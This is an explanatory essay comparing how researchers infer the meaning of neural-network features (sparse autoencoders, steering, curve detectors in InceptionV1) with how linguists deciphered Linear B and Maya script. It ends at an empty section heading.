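# Inferring what the internal representations of neural networks mean

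## Internal representations and the evidence for their meaning

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers called weights. Developers choose a training procedure and some data, and the procedure adjusts the weights until the network does its task well. When the trained network processes an input, it computes many intermediate numbers before producing an output. The numbers at any one point in this process make up an *activation*. Researchers treat an activation as a vector, which is a list of numbers that can also be seen as a position in a space with one dimension per number.

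Machine learning researchers often call any activation a "representation". The word suggests that an activation is about something, for instance that a language model has an internal state for "verb" or for "Paris". Nobody put such meanings there, so researchers have to infer them. Much of the field of mechanistic interpretability consists of attempts to do this, which usually produce a *label*, a short description in human language that a researcher attaches to part of a network. The work somewhat resembles deciphering an ancient script, which linguists can do only under certain conditions, such as having enough text.

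### From text to activations

Most of this research concerns transformers, the type of network behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. A transformer language model takes in text and scores every word piece in its vocabulary by how likely it is to come next. Most English speakers would continue "She warmed the pot and poured the" with "tea", and so would a decent language model.

The model first cuts the text into word pieces, or tokens. For simplicity, we treat each of the seven words as one token. A lookup table called the embedding then turns each token into a vector. These vectors may have hundreds of entries in small models and tens of thousands in large ones, according to *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021).

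The seven vectors then pass through a series of layers, each of which does two things. An attention step moves information between positions, so that the vector at the second "the" can pick up something from "pot". Then a multi-layer perceptron, or MLP, transforms the vector at each position on its own. Neither step overwrites what was there. Each computes an update and adds it, which makes the vector at a given position a running total. This running total is the *residual stream*. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, give the rule for layer ℓ as

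h(ℓ) = h(ℓ−1) + Attn(h(ℓ−1)) + MLP(h′(ℓ))

where h(ℓ−1) is the stream as the previous layer left it and h′(ℓ) is the stream just after the attention update. (The formula leaves out a rescaling step that matters little here.) Applying the rule repeatedly shows that the stream at any layer equals the original embedding plus every update so far. This is convenient for interpretation, because one can ask of each component separately what it added.

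Finally, the model multiplies the vector at the last position by a matrix called the *unembedding*. This matrix has one row per token in the vocabulary, and a token's score is the dot product of its row with the vector. "Tea" gets a high score if the vector at the second "the" points in roughly the same direction as the row for "tea".

The word "the" does not itself suggest tea, though. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues consider a transformer with no layers, in which the embedding goes straight to the unembedding. Such a model can only learn which token tends to follow which, for example that "Obama" often follows "Barack". On the tea sentence, it would predict whatever commonly follows "the". In a full model, then, the layers must have brought information from "pot" and "poured" to the last position. Interpretability researchers want to find out what that information is and what form it takes.

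### Neurons, directions and superposition

The individual *neuron* is the obvious place to look. Inside the MLP, the model multiplies the stream vector by a matrix to get a longer list of numbers, typically four times as long. It then applies a simple function to each number. The classic choice, ReLU, sets negative numbers to zero and leaves the rest unchanged. Each entry in the longer list is a neuron, and a second matrix converts the list back into an update for the stream. Because the function acts on each entry separately, it makes sense to ask what a particular neuron is for.

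It makes much less sense to ask what a single entry of the residual stream means. If someone rotated the whole space of the stream and adjusted every matrix that reads from it or adds to it to match, the model would behave exactly as before, even though every entry would hold a different number. There is therefore no particular reason to expect the 300th entry, for example, to mean anything. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) uses the word "neuron" only where the network's design singles out particular axes. Elsewhere, researchers have to look for a *direction*, a line through activation space along which some property may vary. The classic example comes from word embeddings, where "king" minus "man" plus "woman" gives roughly "queen", as if one direction encoded gender. To measure how much of a direction an activation contains, researchers take the dot product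 of the two. Barez and colleagues regard the idea that networks encode properties as directions as a useful approximation that holds in some settings, since there are also good counterexamples.

Even neurons are often hard to label. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, studied a small language model with 512 neurons and found one that was active on academic citations, English dialogue, Korean text and HTTP requests (the messages browsers send to websites). Researchers call such a neuron polysemantic. The leading explanation is *superposition*, in which the network encodes more features than it has dimensions, so the features have to overlap. Here a *feature* is a candidate unit of meaning inside the network, usually a direction. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, point out that people also use "feature"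 for the property in the input, such as a curve in a picture, and that this blurs the distinction between the internal state and what it is about.

Two features can share one dimension with little loss of information if each is rarely active. Suppose one feature raises a number by x₁ and the other lowers it by x₂, so the network stores only x₁ − x₂. Applying ReLU to that number, and separately to its negative, recovers both values exactly as long as only one feature is active. If both are active, they partly or wholly cancel, and information is lost. But if each is active on one input in a hundred, independently of the other, both are active on only one input in ten thousand.

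Small networks learn such arrangements without being designed to. Elhage, Hume and colleagues trained one to compress five invented properties into two dimensions and then reconstruct them. When the properties were always present, the network represented the two most important at right angles and dropped the other three. When the properties were rarely present, it stored more of them, with some interference between them.

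So superposition can happen, but whether it explains the polysemantic neurons in large language models is less certain, and Barez and colleagues still class it as a hypothesis. Bricken and colleagues give an example of how a neuron could become polysemantic without superposition. Their model has a single neuron that is either on or off, and there are four equally common situations, A to D, each of which calls for a different next word. If the neuron is on only for A, the model predicts the right word for A and splits its probability evenly among three words the rest of the time, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, or about 0.8. If the neuron is on for both A and B, the model always splits its probability evenly between two words, and the loss is ln 2, or about 0.7. The second loss is lower, so training favours the neuron that is on for both A and B.

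### How a sparse autoencoder finds features

If features are overlapping directions, researchers need some way of pulling them apart. The most common tool is the *sparse autoencoder*, a small separate network that they train on the activations of the model under study. Given an activation x, it computes a strength fᵢ for each entry in a long list of directions dᵢ, and then tries to rebuild x from them:

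f = ReLU(W(x − b) + c)

x̂ = b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …

Here W is a matrix and b and c are constant offsets. Training adjusts all of these, and the directions too, to make the following loss small on average:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(|f₁| + |f₂| + …)

The squared term is the reconstruction error, and the other term is a sparsity penalty weighted by λ. The penalty makes the autoencoder reconstruct each input from a few active features. Without it, the autoencoder could reconstruct x from small contributions by nearly all the features, which would not help explain x.

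The loss penalises the total strength of the active features. Penalising their number would be more direct, but training works by slight changes, and the number stays the same when a strength changes slightly, so it couldn't guide training. Penalising total strength makes the autoencoder underestimate the strengths of even those features that are plainly present. Researchers also usually fix the length of every direction at one. Otherwise the autoencoder could halve all the strengths and double the lengths of all the directions, which would reduce the penalty without making anything sparser.

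Bricken and colleagues trained autoencoders on 8 billion activations from a 512-neuron layer. Each autoencoder learned a set of between 512 and 131,072 directions, and they examined one set of 4,096 in detail.

For the word "poured" in the tea sentence, a sparse autoencoder might give feature 2117 a strength of 4.1, feature 88 a strength of 0.7 and every other feature zero. It doesn't name the features. Nothing in the loss refers to words or human concepts, and even the numbering is arbitrary, since shuffling the features would leave the loss unchanged. A person or another language model names a feature later by looking at its *activating examples*, the inputs on which it is most active, and proposing what they have in common. How to score such proposals is a research problem in itself. The loss also doesn't depend on what the rest of the model does with the activation. Bricken and colleagues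 consider this useful because downstream effects, which played no part in finding the features, can serve as a check on the labels.

### What a label claims

Labeling a feature "tea" may be a claim about what activates it, how it affects the model's output, or what it represents in the model's own processing. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) recommends that a feature's description cover both its causes and its effects, and that it be treated as a hypothesis until tested. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a review of 138 studies, uses sentiment as an example. A feature may predict whether a text is positive, be useful for making the model write more positively, or be what the model itself relies on to judge sentiment. Evidence for any one of these does not establish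 the others.

The inputs that activate a feature can have little obvious connection to its effect on the model's output. Suppose that nearly all the activating examples of feature 2117 are passages about making tea, and a researcher labels it "tea". She then *steers* the model by adding the feature to its residual stream while it is writing about house painting. The model starts to write "colour" for "color" and "grey" for "gray", but doesn't mention tea. "Active on passages about tea" fairly describes her examples, and "shifts spelling towards British usage" fairly describes the effect, but she could not have guessed either description from the other.

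A third description, that the feature stands for the writer being British, might explain both. Tea would then be one cue among many, and would have dominated the list only because she happened to draw her examples from cookery blogs. If this description is right, the feature should also be active on a report of a county cricket match that doesn't mention tea. It might also be active on an American's essay about tea. That activation would be correct if the feature means "tea" but an error if it means "British writer", and the error would explain why the model continues the essay with the British spelling "colour".

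Neuroscientists face the same problem when interpreting brain activity. *Three aspects of representation in neuroscience* (Baker, Lansdell and Kording, 2022) distinguishes the correlation between neural activity and some content, the activity's characteristic effect on behaviour, and the purpose that the behaviour serves.

### Structural and behavioural signatures

The evidence for a label can come from how the network is built or from how it behaves. A *structural signature* is evidence from a network's weights, connections or geometry. For example, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues noticed that some MLP neurons have input and output weights that point in nearly opposite directions. Such a neuron picks up a direction in the residual stream and adds its negative back, so it may delete information that later layers no longer need. The weights alone are enough to suggest this, but it is harder to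 tell from them whether the neuron always deletes information or does so only under some conditions.

A *behavioural signature* is evidence from observing when a representation is active and what changes when someone alters it. Such evidence comes from activating examples, steering and *ablation*, which means removing a representation to see what happens. Sharkey and colleagues describe a related experiment in which researchers run a model on "the capital of France is" but swap in an activation from "the capital of Italy is". If the answer changes from Paris to Rome, that activation matters for the difference between the two prompts. The experiment doesn't show whether it also matters for anything the prompts share, such as the fact that the answer is a city.

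Structure can also be evidence about effects. Multiplying a feature's direction by the unembedding matrix shows which tokens' logits it raises directly, so the researcher with feature 2117 might have seen "colour" ranked near the top before she steered anything. This method misses effects that run through later layers, so she would need an intervention to find those.

Even an intervention that produces the intended change may reveal little about what the unedited model does. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe a result from Makelov and colleagues, who altered a model along a direction with two parts. One part tracked the concept in question but was disconnected from the output, while the other could affect the output but was normally inactive. The edit let the first part drive the second, which changed the answer through a route that the model had not been using.

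### Use and the possibility of error

Philosophers who write about representation generally hold that it requires more than correlation. Tree rings carry information about a tree's age, as *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* (2026) notes, without requiring anything like a mind. *Is there a future for AI without representation?* (2025) compares a rock with a thermometer. Both convey information about the temperature, but only the thermometer has the function of indicating it, and only the thermometer can be wrong.

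*Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* (Harding, 2023) turns these intuitions into criteria for language models. On these criteria, an activation represents a property if it carries information about the property, the system uses that information to perform its task, and the activation could, at least in principle, misrepresent the property. Harding offers the criteria as building blocks for a theory and does not claim that they are strictly necessary and sufficient.

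The requirement that a network use the information it represents matters for a popular method, the *probe*, which is a simple classifier that researchers train to read a chosen property from activations. A probe can succeed by reading information that the rest of the network doesn't use. The philosopher David Chalmers raises this as a general problem for probing in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), but allows that interventions can sometimes supply the missing evidence of use. *Use and usability* (2026) argues similarly that decodable information in a brain has no role in producing or explaining behaviour if no other part of the system has access to it.

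The case for allowing that a representation can be wrong is that such errors can explain a model's failures. Harding imagines that BERT, a language model from 2018, judges the sentence "John danced waltzes across the room" to be ungrammatical, and that a researcher explains this by saying BERT mistook "waltzes" for a verb. This explanation assumes that BERT has an internal state that tracks parts of speech, and that the state is wrong about "waltzes". The researcher could test the explanation by changing that state to "noun" and seeing whether BERT then accepts the sentence.

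The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* discusses an older argument, the disjunction problem. If a state means whatever causes it, then a state that dogs usually cause and a blow to the head occasionally causes means "dog or blow to the head", and it can never be mistaken. By the same reasoning, feature 2117 would mean "British writer or American writing about tea", and no observation could count against that label.

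*Representation in large language models* (2025) agrees with Harding about information and largely about use, but leaves misrepresentation out of the test for whether something is a representation, on the ground that representation and misrepresentation do not explain anything by themselves. That may be right as a definition, but a researcher choosing between the labels "tea" and "British writer" cannot tell which is correct from inputs that fit both. She needs an input like the American's essay, where one label implies that the feature activated in error.

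## How Linear B was read, and the conditions linguists rely on

Scholars of ancient scripts also have to choose between rival readings, and nobody who wrote the texts is alive to correct them. Linear B is a good case because the main readings turned out to be right and its decipherer, the architect Michael Ventris, circulated his working as he went, mistakes included. The archaeologist Arthur Evans began digging up clay tablets in this script at the palace of Knossos on Crete in 1900, but for half a century nobody knew how the signs sounded or which language they recorded. Chadwick (1958), a classicist who joined Ventris a few weeks after the breakthrough, tells the story in *The Decipherment of Linear B*.

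### What scholars knew before they could read a word

Most of the text on the tablets consists of groups of two to eight signs, with small vertical strokes between the groups. The groups use just under 90 different signs. According to Braović, Krstinić and colleagues (2024), in *A Systematic Review of Computational Approaches to Deciphering Bronze Age Aegean*, an alphabet usually has at most 36 signs, a pure syllabary has 40 to 90, and a script with signs for whole words needs hundreds or thousands. Linear B was therefore probably a syllabary, in which each sign represents a vowel or a consonant plus a vowel. Chadwick remarks that many would-be decipherers ignored this elementary point.

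Other signs stand alone in front of numerals, and some are plainly pictures of a man, a woman, a horse or a pot. So the tablets were lists, and scholars could work out the rough meaning of some words from their position. A word followed by the sign for "man" and the number 1 was probably a man's name. A word in front of the sum at the bottom had to mean "total". Two words that often followed entries for women, with small numbers after them, seemed to mean "boys" and "girls", though Evans and another early scholar guessed wrongly which was which.

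In the 1940s the American classicist Alice Kober asked whether words in this language changed their endings, as Latin words do. She found sets of words that were identical except at the end. Here is one set of that kind, in the numbers that scholars now use for the signs:

08-73-30-41-36  
08-73-30-41-57  
08-73-30-12

The University of Cambridge's *The Decipherment Process* explains the inference with the Italian for "good", which is *buono* for masculine nouns and *buona* for feminine ones. A syllabary would spell these bu-o-no and bu-o-na. The last signs differ only in their vowel, because the consonant n belongs to the stem. By the same reasoning, signs 41 and 12 should share a consonant and differ in their vowel. If several words change in the same way, the last signs of their short forms should all share a vowel.

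Kober used this reasoning to arrange ten signs in a small table, with a row for each consonant and a column for each vowel. She published it in 1948 without proposing any sounds. Wheeler, in *Charting the Unknown*, compared the table with the sound values scholars now accept and found that all ten signs were in the right groups. Kober placed ten more signs in her notebook but never published those placements, which Wheeler found much less accurate.

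### From the grid to Greek

Ventris enlarged the table into what he called the grid. He could do so because in 1951 Emmett Bennett published tablets from Pylos, on the Greek mainland, with a reliable list showing which shapes were separate signs and which were variants of the same sign. Ventris looked for more links like Kober's and for other kinds of links. In one name, for example, a scribe had written sign 38 and then corrected it to 28, which suggested that the two sounded alike.

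He also counted how often each sign occurred at each position in a word. In a syllabary, a sign for a plain vowel should be common at the start of words and rare in the middle, because most vowels in the middle follow a consonant and are written together with it as one sign. Sign 08 fitted this pattern. Evans had noticed it at the start of many words, but he thought it looked like a double axe, a religious symbol on Crete, and decided that it marked religious words.

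This is part of the grid as it stood in February 1952:

| | Vowel I | Vowel II | Vowel V |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consonant VI | 37 | 05 | 66 |
| Consonant VII | 41 | 12 | 31 |
| Consonant VIII | 30 | 52 | 06 |

Ventris then guessed that the words in Kober's sets were names of Cretan towns. Place names often survive a change of language, so some of them might match names in later Greek texts. He assumed that sign 08 was *a*. Signs 06 and 37 closely resembled the signs for *na* and *ti* in the Cypriot syllabary, a later script that scholars could already read. If they also had the same sounds, the consonant of the bottom row was n and the vowel of the first column was i, so 30 had to be *ni*.

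Amnisos was the harbour of Knossos, and a syllabary would spell it something like a-mi-ni-so. Only one suitable word on the tablets, 08-73-30-12, had 08 and 30 in the right places. This made 73 *mi* and 12 *so*. The grid already had 73 in the same column as 30, as expected if both end in i.

The three guesses *na*, *ti* and *so* give a sound to every row and column in the table above, which fixes nine signs. Sign 52 becomes *no*. Sign 70 is also in the second column, so the word 70-52-12 reads ?o-no-so, which is surely Knossos. The two forms of the word for "total", 05-12 and 05-31, read *to-so* and *to-sa*, which match the Greek for "so much" and "so many". The sounds came from the name of a harbour and a script on Cyprus, while the meaning came from sums at the bottom of lists, so they are unlikely to agree by luck. The words for "boy" and "girl" read *ko-wo* and *ko-wa*, which match *korwos*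 and *korwa*, the early Greek forms that linguists reconstruct from later dialects.

Since he was eighteen, Ventris had favoured the theory that the tablets were in a relative of Etruscan, a language of ancient Italy. When he wrote a note in June 1952 on the possibility that the language was Greek, he called it a frivolous digression and warned that it would probably end in absurdities. On 1 July he announced on BBC radio that the tablets were in Greek, but four weeks later he wrote to Chadwick that he doubted the whole thing every other day.

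He had some reason to. To read the tablets as Greek, he had to suppose that the scribes left out l, m, n, r and s at the end of a syllable, and used one set of signs for both l and r and another for k, kh and g. Thus *ka-ko* is *khalkos*, "bronze". Rules like these let a reader find Greek words almost anywhere, as complained the French philologist Pierre Chantraine, who nevertheless accepted the decipherment. The Bulgarian scholar Georgiev had earlier given himself even more freedom. He read the tablets as partly Greek and explained anything that made no sense in Greek as a remnant of an older language. Where scholars now read "in the month of Karaerios", he read "to the great grandmother-eagle".

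### The tripod tablet

Ventris needed a test on text that had played no part in choosing the sound values, and he got one in May 1953. Carl Blegen, who was excavating Pylos, had found more tablets the previous year, but nobody had looked at them closely until he returned to them that spring. He tried Ventris's values on one that listed pots, with a small drawing beside each entry:

| Word on the tablet | Meaning in Greek | Drawing |
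|---|---|---|
| ti-ri-po-de | two tripods | a three-legged cauldron, with the number 2 |
| qe-to-ro-we | four-eared | a pot with four handles |
| ti-ri-o-we | three-eared | a pot with three handles |
| a-no-we | without ears | a pot with no handles |

"Ear" is the usual Greek word for the handle of a pot. Blegen asked in his letter whether coincidence was ruled out. Chadwick thought the odds against it were astronomical, and the tablet finally convinced Bennett, who had been wavering. Two years later Chadwick found the missing end of a Knossos tablet in a museum storeroom. The tablet shows two rows of horse-like heads, and the new piece contained the words that introduce them, *i-qo* and *o-no*, "horses" and "asses". Evans had seen the main part decades earlier. Using Cypriot values, he had read the word beside the smaller heads as *po-lo*, close to the Greek for "foal", but rejected the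 reading because he was sure the language wasn't Greek.

The tripod tablet does not fit the decipherment perfectly. One adjective has the ending that Greek uses for exactly two things, but the number beside it is 1. Chadwick puts this down to a slip by the scribe, whose next entry correctly has the same ending with the number 2. That explanation is reasonable only because the rest of the system is regular enough to show what the scribe should have written. The descriptions of the tripods are a harder problem, because several translations are possible and the tablet gives no evidence for choosing between them.

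Zender (2017), in *Theory and Method in Maya Decipherment*, thinks popular accounts make too much of Ventris's lack of a bilingual text, meaning one that repeats its message in a known language. Ventris had pictures that anyone could recognise, such as the horse and the tripod, and Linear B shares at least six syllabic signs with the Cypriot script. Zender also thinks some details of the script remain obscure because there is no bilingual. Judson, in *The Undeciphered Signs of Linear B*, reports that nearly a sixth of the signs still have no certain value, in many cases because too few examples survive.

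### Five conditions and a standard of proof

The archaeologist Michael Coe proposed five conditions that lie behind successful decipherments. In Zender's version they are as follows.

| Condition | What scholars need | What they had for Linear B |
|---|---|---|
| Script type | the kind of writing system, usually from the number of signs | fewer than 90 signs, so a syllabary |
| Corpus | enough text to compare signs in many settings | thousands of tablets |
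| Language | a language that is known or that linguists can reconstruct | early Greek, though nobody knew this at first |
| Cultural context | names, places and titles from the society concerned | Cretan towns in later Greek texts |
| External constraint | a bilingual text or some other link to something known | pictures and the Cypriot signs |

Zender treats these as measures of how much scholars can learn as well as preconditions for starting. Etruscan lacks one of them, because no known language is close enough to explain its words. Many inscriptions survive, and anyone with a little training can read them aloud because the alphabet is adapted from Greek. Ferrara and Tamburini (2022), in *Advanced Techniques for the Decipherment of Ancient Scripts*, use Etruscan to distinguish reading a script, which means assigning sounds to its signs, from deciphering it, which also requires identifying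 or reconstructing the language. They add that the Etruscan texts are mostly dedications, epitaphs and names engraved on mirrors, which contain little evidence of grammar, and that even the few bilinguals have not helped much. So a large corpus and a known script are not enough, and a link to a known language may not be enough either if it covers only a few names.

Zender accepts a reading only when it has "a redundancy of proof", a phrase he takes from the Maya scholars Houston and Martin. A good reading should rest on more evidence than it needs, from independent sources. The epigrapher David Stuart suggests at least three independent contexts.

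Maya writing shows why one context is not enough. In a Maya book, a pair of signs stands above a picture of a dog. The archaeologist Eric Thompson said that one sign showed the dog's ribs and the other was a symbol of death, citing a Mexican belief that dogs guide the dead to the underworld. The Soviet scholar Yuri Knorozov read the signs as the syllables *tzu* and *lu*, which spell *tzul*, a Yucatec Maya word for "dog". Both accounts fit the picture, but Knorozov's *tzu* also occurs in *ku-tzu*, which gives *kutz*, "turkey", next to a picture of a turkey. His *lu* occurs in *bu-lu-ku*, which gives *buluk*, "eleven", where the calendar requires an eleven. Knorozov objected that Thompson's reading could not help anyone interpret any other hieroglyph. A label that only summarises the examples that activate a neuron or feature has the same weakness.

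### Distribution, substitution and convention

Decipherers also rely on assumptions that linguists make about every language. One is that a word's meaning shows in its distribution, the set of contexts where it occurs. Zellig Harris developed this idea in *Distributional Structure* (1954). "Oculist" and "eye doctor", for instance, mean nearly the same thing and occur in nearly the same sentences. Scholars used distribution to identify names and totals on the tablets before they knew any sounds. The mix-up over "boys" and "girls" shows the limits of this method. Both words occur after entries for women and before small numbers, so scholars could tell from distribution that the words belonged together but not which was which.

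To find the units of a language, linguists substitute one piece for another and see whether anything changes. "Pat" and "bat" are a minimal pair, two words that differ in one sound, so p and b are separate units in English. The p in "pin" comes with a puff of air that the p in "spin" lacks, but no two English words differ only in that puff, so linguists count both sounds as one unit. In Hindi, the same difference can distinguish two words. Whether a difference matters depends on the system, so linguists cannot determine it by measuring the sound. A linguist with a living speaker can try any substitution, but Ventris could only look for ones that scribes had happened to make, such as the corrected name. Researchers who study neural networks are better off in this respect, because they can make their own substitutions through ablation and steering.

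Linguists also assume that signs are conventional, meaning that a sign has its sound because its users agree on it, and that people write in order to be understood. Chadwick says that codes are designed to baffle outsiders, whereas a script is "only puzzling by accident". The scribes put strokes between words, spelled fairly consistently and added pictures, which all helped Ventris. But they wrote for readers who knew the circumstances. One Pylos tablet lists fourteen women, slaves of the priestess, "on account of sacred gold". Scholars can translate every word but have no idea what transaction the tablet recorded.

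### How much text is enough

In theory, Chadwick notes, anyone can break any code with enough text. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, had worked out how much is enough in *Communication Theory of Secrecy Systems* (1949). His answer is the unicity distance, the length at which only one solution is likely to make sense:

U = H(K) / D

H(K) is the uncertainty about the key, in bits. D is the redundancy of the language, the number of bits by which its regularities reduce the average information per letter.

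A simple substitution cipher replaces each letter of the alphabet with another throughout. There are 26! ways to do this, and log₂(26!) is about 88 bits. If all letters were equally likely and independent, each would carry log₂(26), or about 4.7 bits. English letters follow one another so predictably that each carries only about 1.5 bits, so the redundancy D is about 3.2 bits per letter. Dividing 88 by 3.2 gives about 28 letters.

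The formula comes from counting the wrong keys that would turn a coded message of N letters into plausible English. There are 2⁸⁸ keys, and a random string of N letters has a chance of roughly 2^(−3.2N) of being plausible English, so about 2^(88 − 3.2N) wrong keys will give plausible messages. For 10 letters that is 2⁵⁶, or tens of quadrillions, so the true message can't be identified. At about 28 letters the number falls to one. At 40 letters the chance that any wrong key works is about one in a trillion.

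The calculation assumes that the codebreaker knows the message is in English, because D comes from the statistics of English, and knows the kind of cipher, because H(K) depends on the number of keys of that kind. It measures how much text is needed to recognise the right key, not how hard that key is to find. An 87-sign script has a key of about 440 bits, so if each sign had the same redundancy as an English letter, around 140 signs of text would be enough. Ventris had thousands of tablets and needed many of them, because he did not know the language and had to discover its grammar from the script.

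Experiments support the idea that a known language makes short texts readable. In *A Computational Approach to Deciphering Unknown Scripts*, Knight and Yamada took Japanese text in kana, the Japanese syllabary, and had a program work out the sound of each sign without being told any of them. The program had only the frequencies of three-sound sequences in Japanese and some general assumptions about how syllabaries work. It got 99% of the sounds right with 200 sentences, 96% with 50, 82% with 20, and 48.5% with five. A version of the program got only 22% of the syllables right from 1,900 phrases and sentences of Chinese, which has thousands of characters, many of them rare.

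Such a program produces speech, which only someone who knows Japanese can understand. No such person exists for Etruscan. Other machine methods try to avoid this problem by matching an unknown vocabulary directly to a known one.

### Whether rival translations can fit all the evidence

The philosopher W. V. Quine argued in *Word and Object* (1960) that, despite what Shannon's result might suggest, no amount of evidence is guaranteed to leave only one translation. He imagines a linguist among people whose language no outsider knows. A rabbit runs past and a speaker says "gavagai". The linguist writes down "rabbit", but the speaker might mean the undetached parts of a rabbit, which are present whenever a rabbit is. Pointing won't help, because anyone who points at a rabbit also points at its parts.

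The linguist could point at a rabbit's ear and then at its foot and ask whether this is the same gavagai as that. If the speaker says yes, "gavagai" seems to mean "rabbit" rather than "rabbit part", since the ear and the foot are different parts. But this assumes that the linguist has correctly translated "the same as". If that phrase really means "belongs to the same animal as", the speaker would also say yes if "gavagai" meant "rabbit part". According to Quine, a translator can always keep one odd translation by adjusting others. He concluded that there is no fact about which translation is correct, which is a stronger claim than that the linguist cannot find out.

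Gareth Evans, another philosopher, replied in *Identity and Predication* (1975) that linguists can distinguish between rival translations by looking at how speakers combine words. Suppose the linguist has learned a word for "white" and meets a brown rabbit with one white foot. If "gavagai" applied to parts of rabbits, speakers should accept "white gavagai", because the foot is a white part. If they refuse, "rabbit" fits better. A defender of the parts translation can say that "white" here means "part of a white animal", but speakers also call paper white, so the word would need a separate rule for paper. Evans thought that a translation should explain why speakers use words as they do in combinations they have never heard before, and that a collection of special rules doesn't explain this.

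This reply is strong if simple, explanatory translations are more likely to be true. Quine agreed that translators prefer simple translations but denied that this makes them correct. The dispute also depends on what evidence an interpreter may use. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* contrasts two later versions of the problem. In Donald Davidson's, the interpreter has only the speaker's behaviour, while in David Lewis's she has every physical fact about the speaker. Quine thought that even those facts would not determine a single correct translation. Researchers who study neural networks are in nearly the same position as Lewis's interpreter, since they can inspect every weight. When two translations of an activation fit a model's outputs equally well, they can at least look for a difference inside the model.

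## Curve detectors in an image classifier

InceptionV1 is an image classifier from 2014 that sorts photographs into categories such as dog breeds. It was not trained to find curves, but Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) argued in *Zoom In* that some of its neurons detect them, using evidence from the network's weights and behaviour. At the time, many researchers doubted that neurons tracked properties people could describe, and a common view was that image classifiers recognise little more than texture. Curves made a good test case because they are only slightly more complicated than edges, and most researchers already accepted that networks contain edge detectors.

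InceptionV1 is a convolutional network, so each layer applies the same neurons at every position in the image. A neuron in an early layer therefore has a separate activation for each small patch. Each of ten neurons in layer 3b is most active on patches that contain a curved line or boundary with a radius of about 60 pixels, at an orientation specific to that neuron.

*Curve Detectors* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2020) lists four claims implied by the label "curve detector". The first is that curves themselves activate the neurons, rather than something that tends to accompany curves. The others are that the neurons respond to curves of many sizes, colours and textures, that they have no second, unrelated role, and that the ten neurons together cover every orientation. Olah and colleagues give seven arguments that the neurons detect curves, four based on the neurons' behaviour and three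 on the weights.

### What activates the neurons

The first argument uses *optimised images*, which researchers make by starting from random noise and repeatedly changing the pixels to raise a neuron's activation (a technique called feature visualisation). For the ten neurons this always produced curves, even when the researchers set the procedure to favour varied images. The optimised images also count against labelling one of the ten, neuron 379, "clock", as someone who saw only photographs might. Many of the photographs that most activate it show clocks, but its optimised images show curves, and everything in those images is there because it raised the activation. The images also contain short lines at right angles to the curve, which nobody has fully explained. One hypothesis is that the lines come from wheel spokes and the marks around clock faces, so clocks may have had some influence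 on the neuron.

An optimised image shows only what activates a neuron most. The neuron might respond weakly to something unrelated, so the second argument uses natural images across the whole range of activations. Cammarata labelled more than 800 image patches by hand without seeing how strongly neuron 379 responded to each. He sorted them into curves, imperfect curves, patches with no curve, and curves more than 45 degrees away from the neuron's orientation. The strongest activations came from clear curves and the weaker ones from curves that were too flat or slightly rotated.

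The results for weak activations are less convincing. Neuron 379 is active in only 11% of cases, and usually only slightly. Strong activations are so rare that, when the researchers extrapolated to the whole dataset, most patches with curves seemed to activate the neuron weakly or not at all. They blamed this partly on labelling errors. They also argued that a count of patches is the wrong measure, and instead weighted each level of activation by its contribution to the neuron's average:

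contribution of level a = a × (probability of a)

On this measure, an activation of 1,000 on one patch in a thousand counts as much as an activation of 10 on one patch in ten. Curves and imperfect curves made up 55% of the total.

That leaves 45% for patches that Cammarata had put in the other two groups. To see what had activated the neuron there, the researchers used the fact that its value before the ReLU is a weighted sum of activations in the previous layer:

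z = b + w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + …

Each term wᵢaᵢ is the exact contribution of one earlier neuron. Images made from these contributions revealed faint curves in many of the patches, and Cammarata and colleagues suggest that the neuron is better than a person at spotting them. They may be right, since Cammarata had looked at so many curves that he began to see afterimages and could no longer tell whether a faint curve was real. But they were now using the network to correct the human labels collected to test it, so the 55% remains the weakest number in their case.

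For the third argument, the researchers drew their own curves and varied the radius and orientation. Some of these drawings raised a neuron's activation to 24 standard deviations above its average on photographs. Colour and brightness made little difference. To test whether the neurons respond to any shape with roughly the right slope, the researchers also drew angles. An angle activated a neuron when one side lined up with part of the neuron's preferred curve, and activated it most when the whole angle resembled that curve. Rounding the corner into an arc raised the activation further. Straight edges partly activated the neurons within a narrow range of orientations. One weakness was that barely visible changes in a curve could shift the activation by several standard deviations.

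The fourth argument is about the ten neurons as a group. The researchers took photographs that strongly activated one neuron and rotated them. As that neuron's activation fell, the activation of the neuron for the next orientation rose. If the neurons instead detected ten different kinds of curved object, such as clocks, wheels and bowls, rotating a picture of one object should not activate the other neurons in turn.

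### Reading the detector from the weights

The fifth argument is based on how the network builds the detectors. A 5 × 5 grid of weights connects each of the simpler curve detectors in layer 3a to each neuron in layer 3b. When the two neurons have similar orientations, the positive weights in the grid form an arc, with zero or slightly negative weights around it. When the orientations are opposed, the weights along the arc are negative. The 3b neuron therefore adds up evidence for small pieces of curve along a larger one. This helps to rule out a second cause of activation that was missing from the test images, because such a cause would need its own weights. Olah and colleagues found no sign of such a cause, though they could not explain many of the smaller weights.

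Sixth, later neurons that detect circles, spirals and three-dimensional curved surfaces take input from the curve detectors, in the arrangement one would expect. This is structural evidence too, and it suggests that the rest of the network uses the detectors.

The account of the weights could be plausible and still leave out most of what makes the neurons respond to curves. For the seventh argument, in *Curve Circuits*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) therefore tested whether weights that fit the account would produce the same behaviour. They set all the weights of a small network by hand, following the account, and ran it on drawn curves. Its neurons approximated the real ones across a range of radii and orientations. Because the comparison used drawings, it is less informative about photographs, where most of the unexplained activations occurred.

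### Whether the proof is redundant

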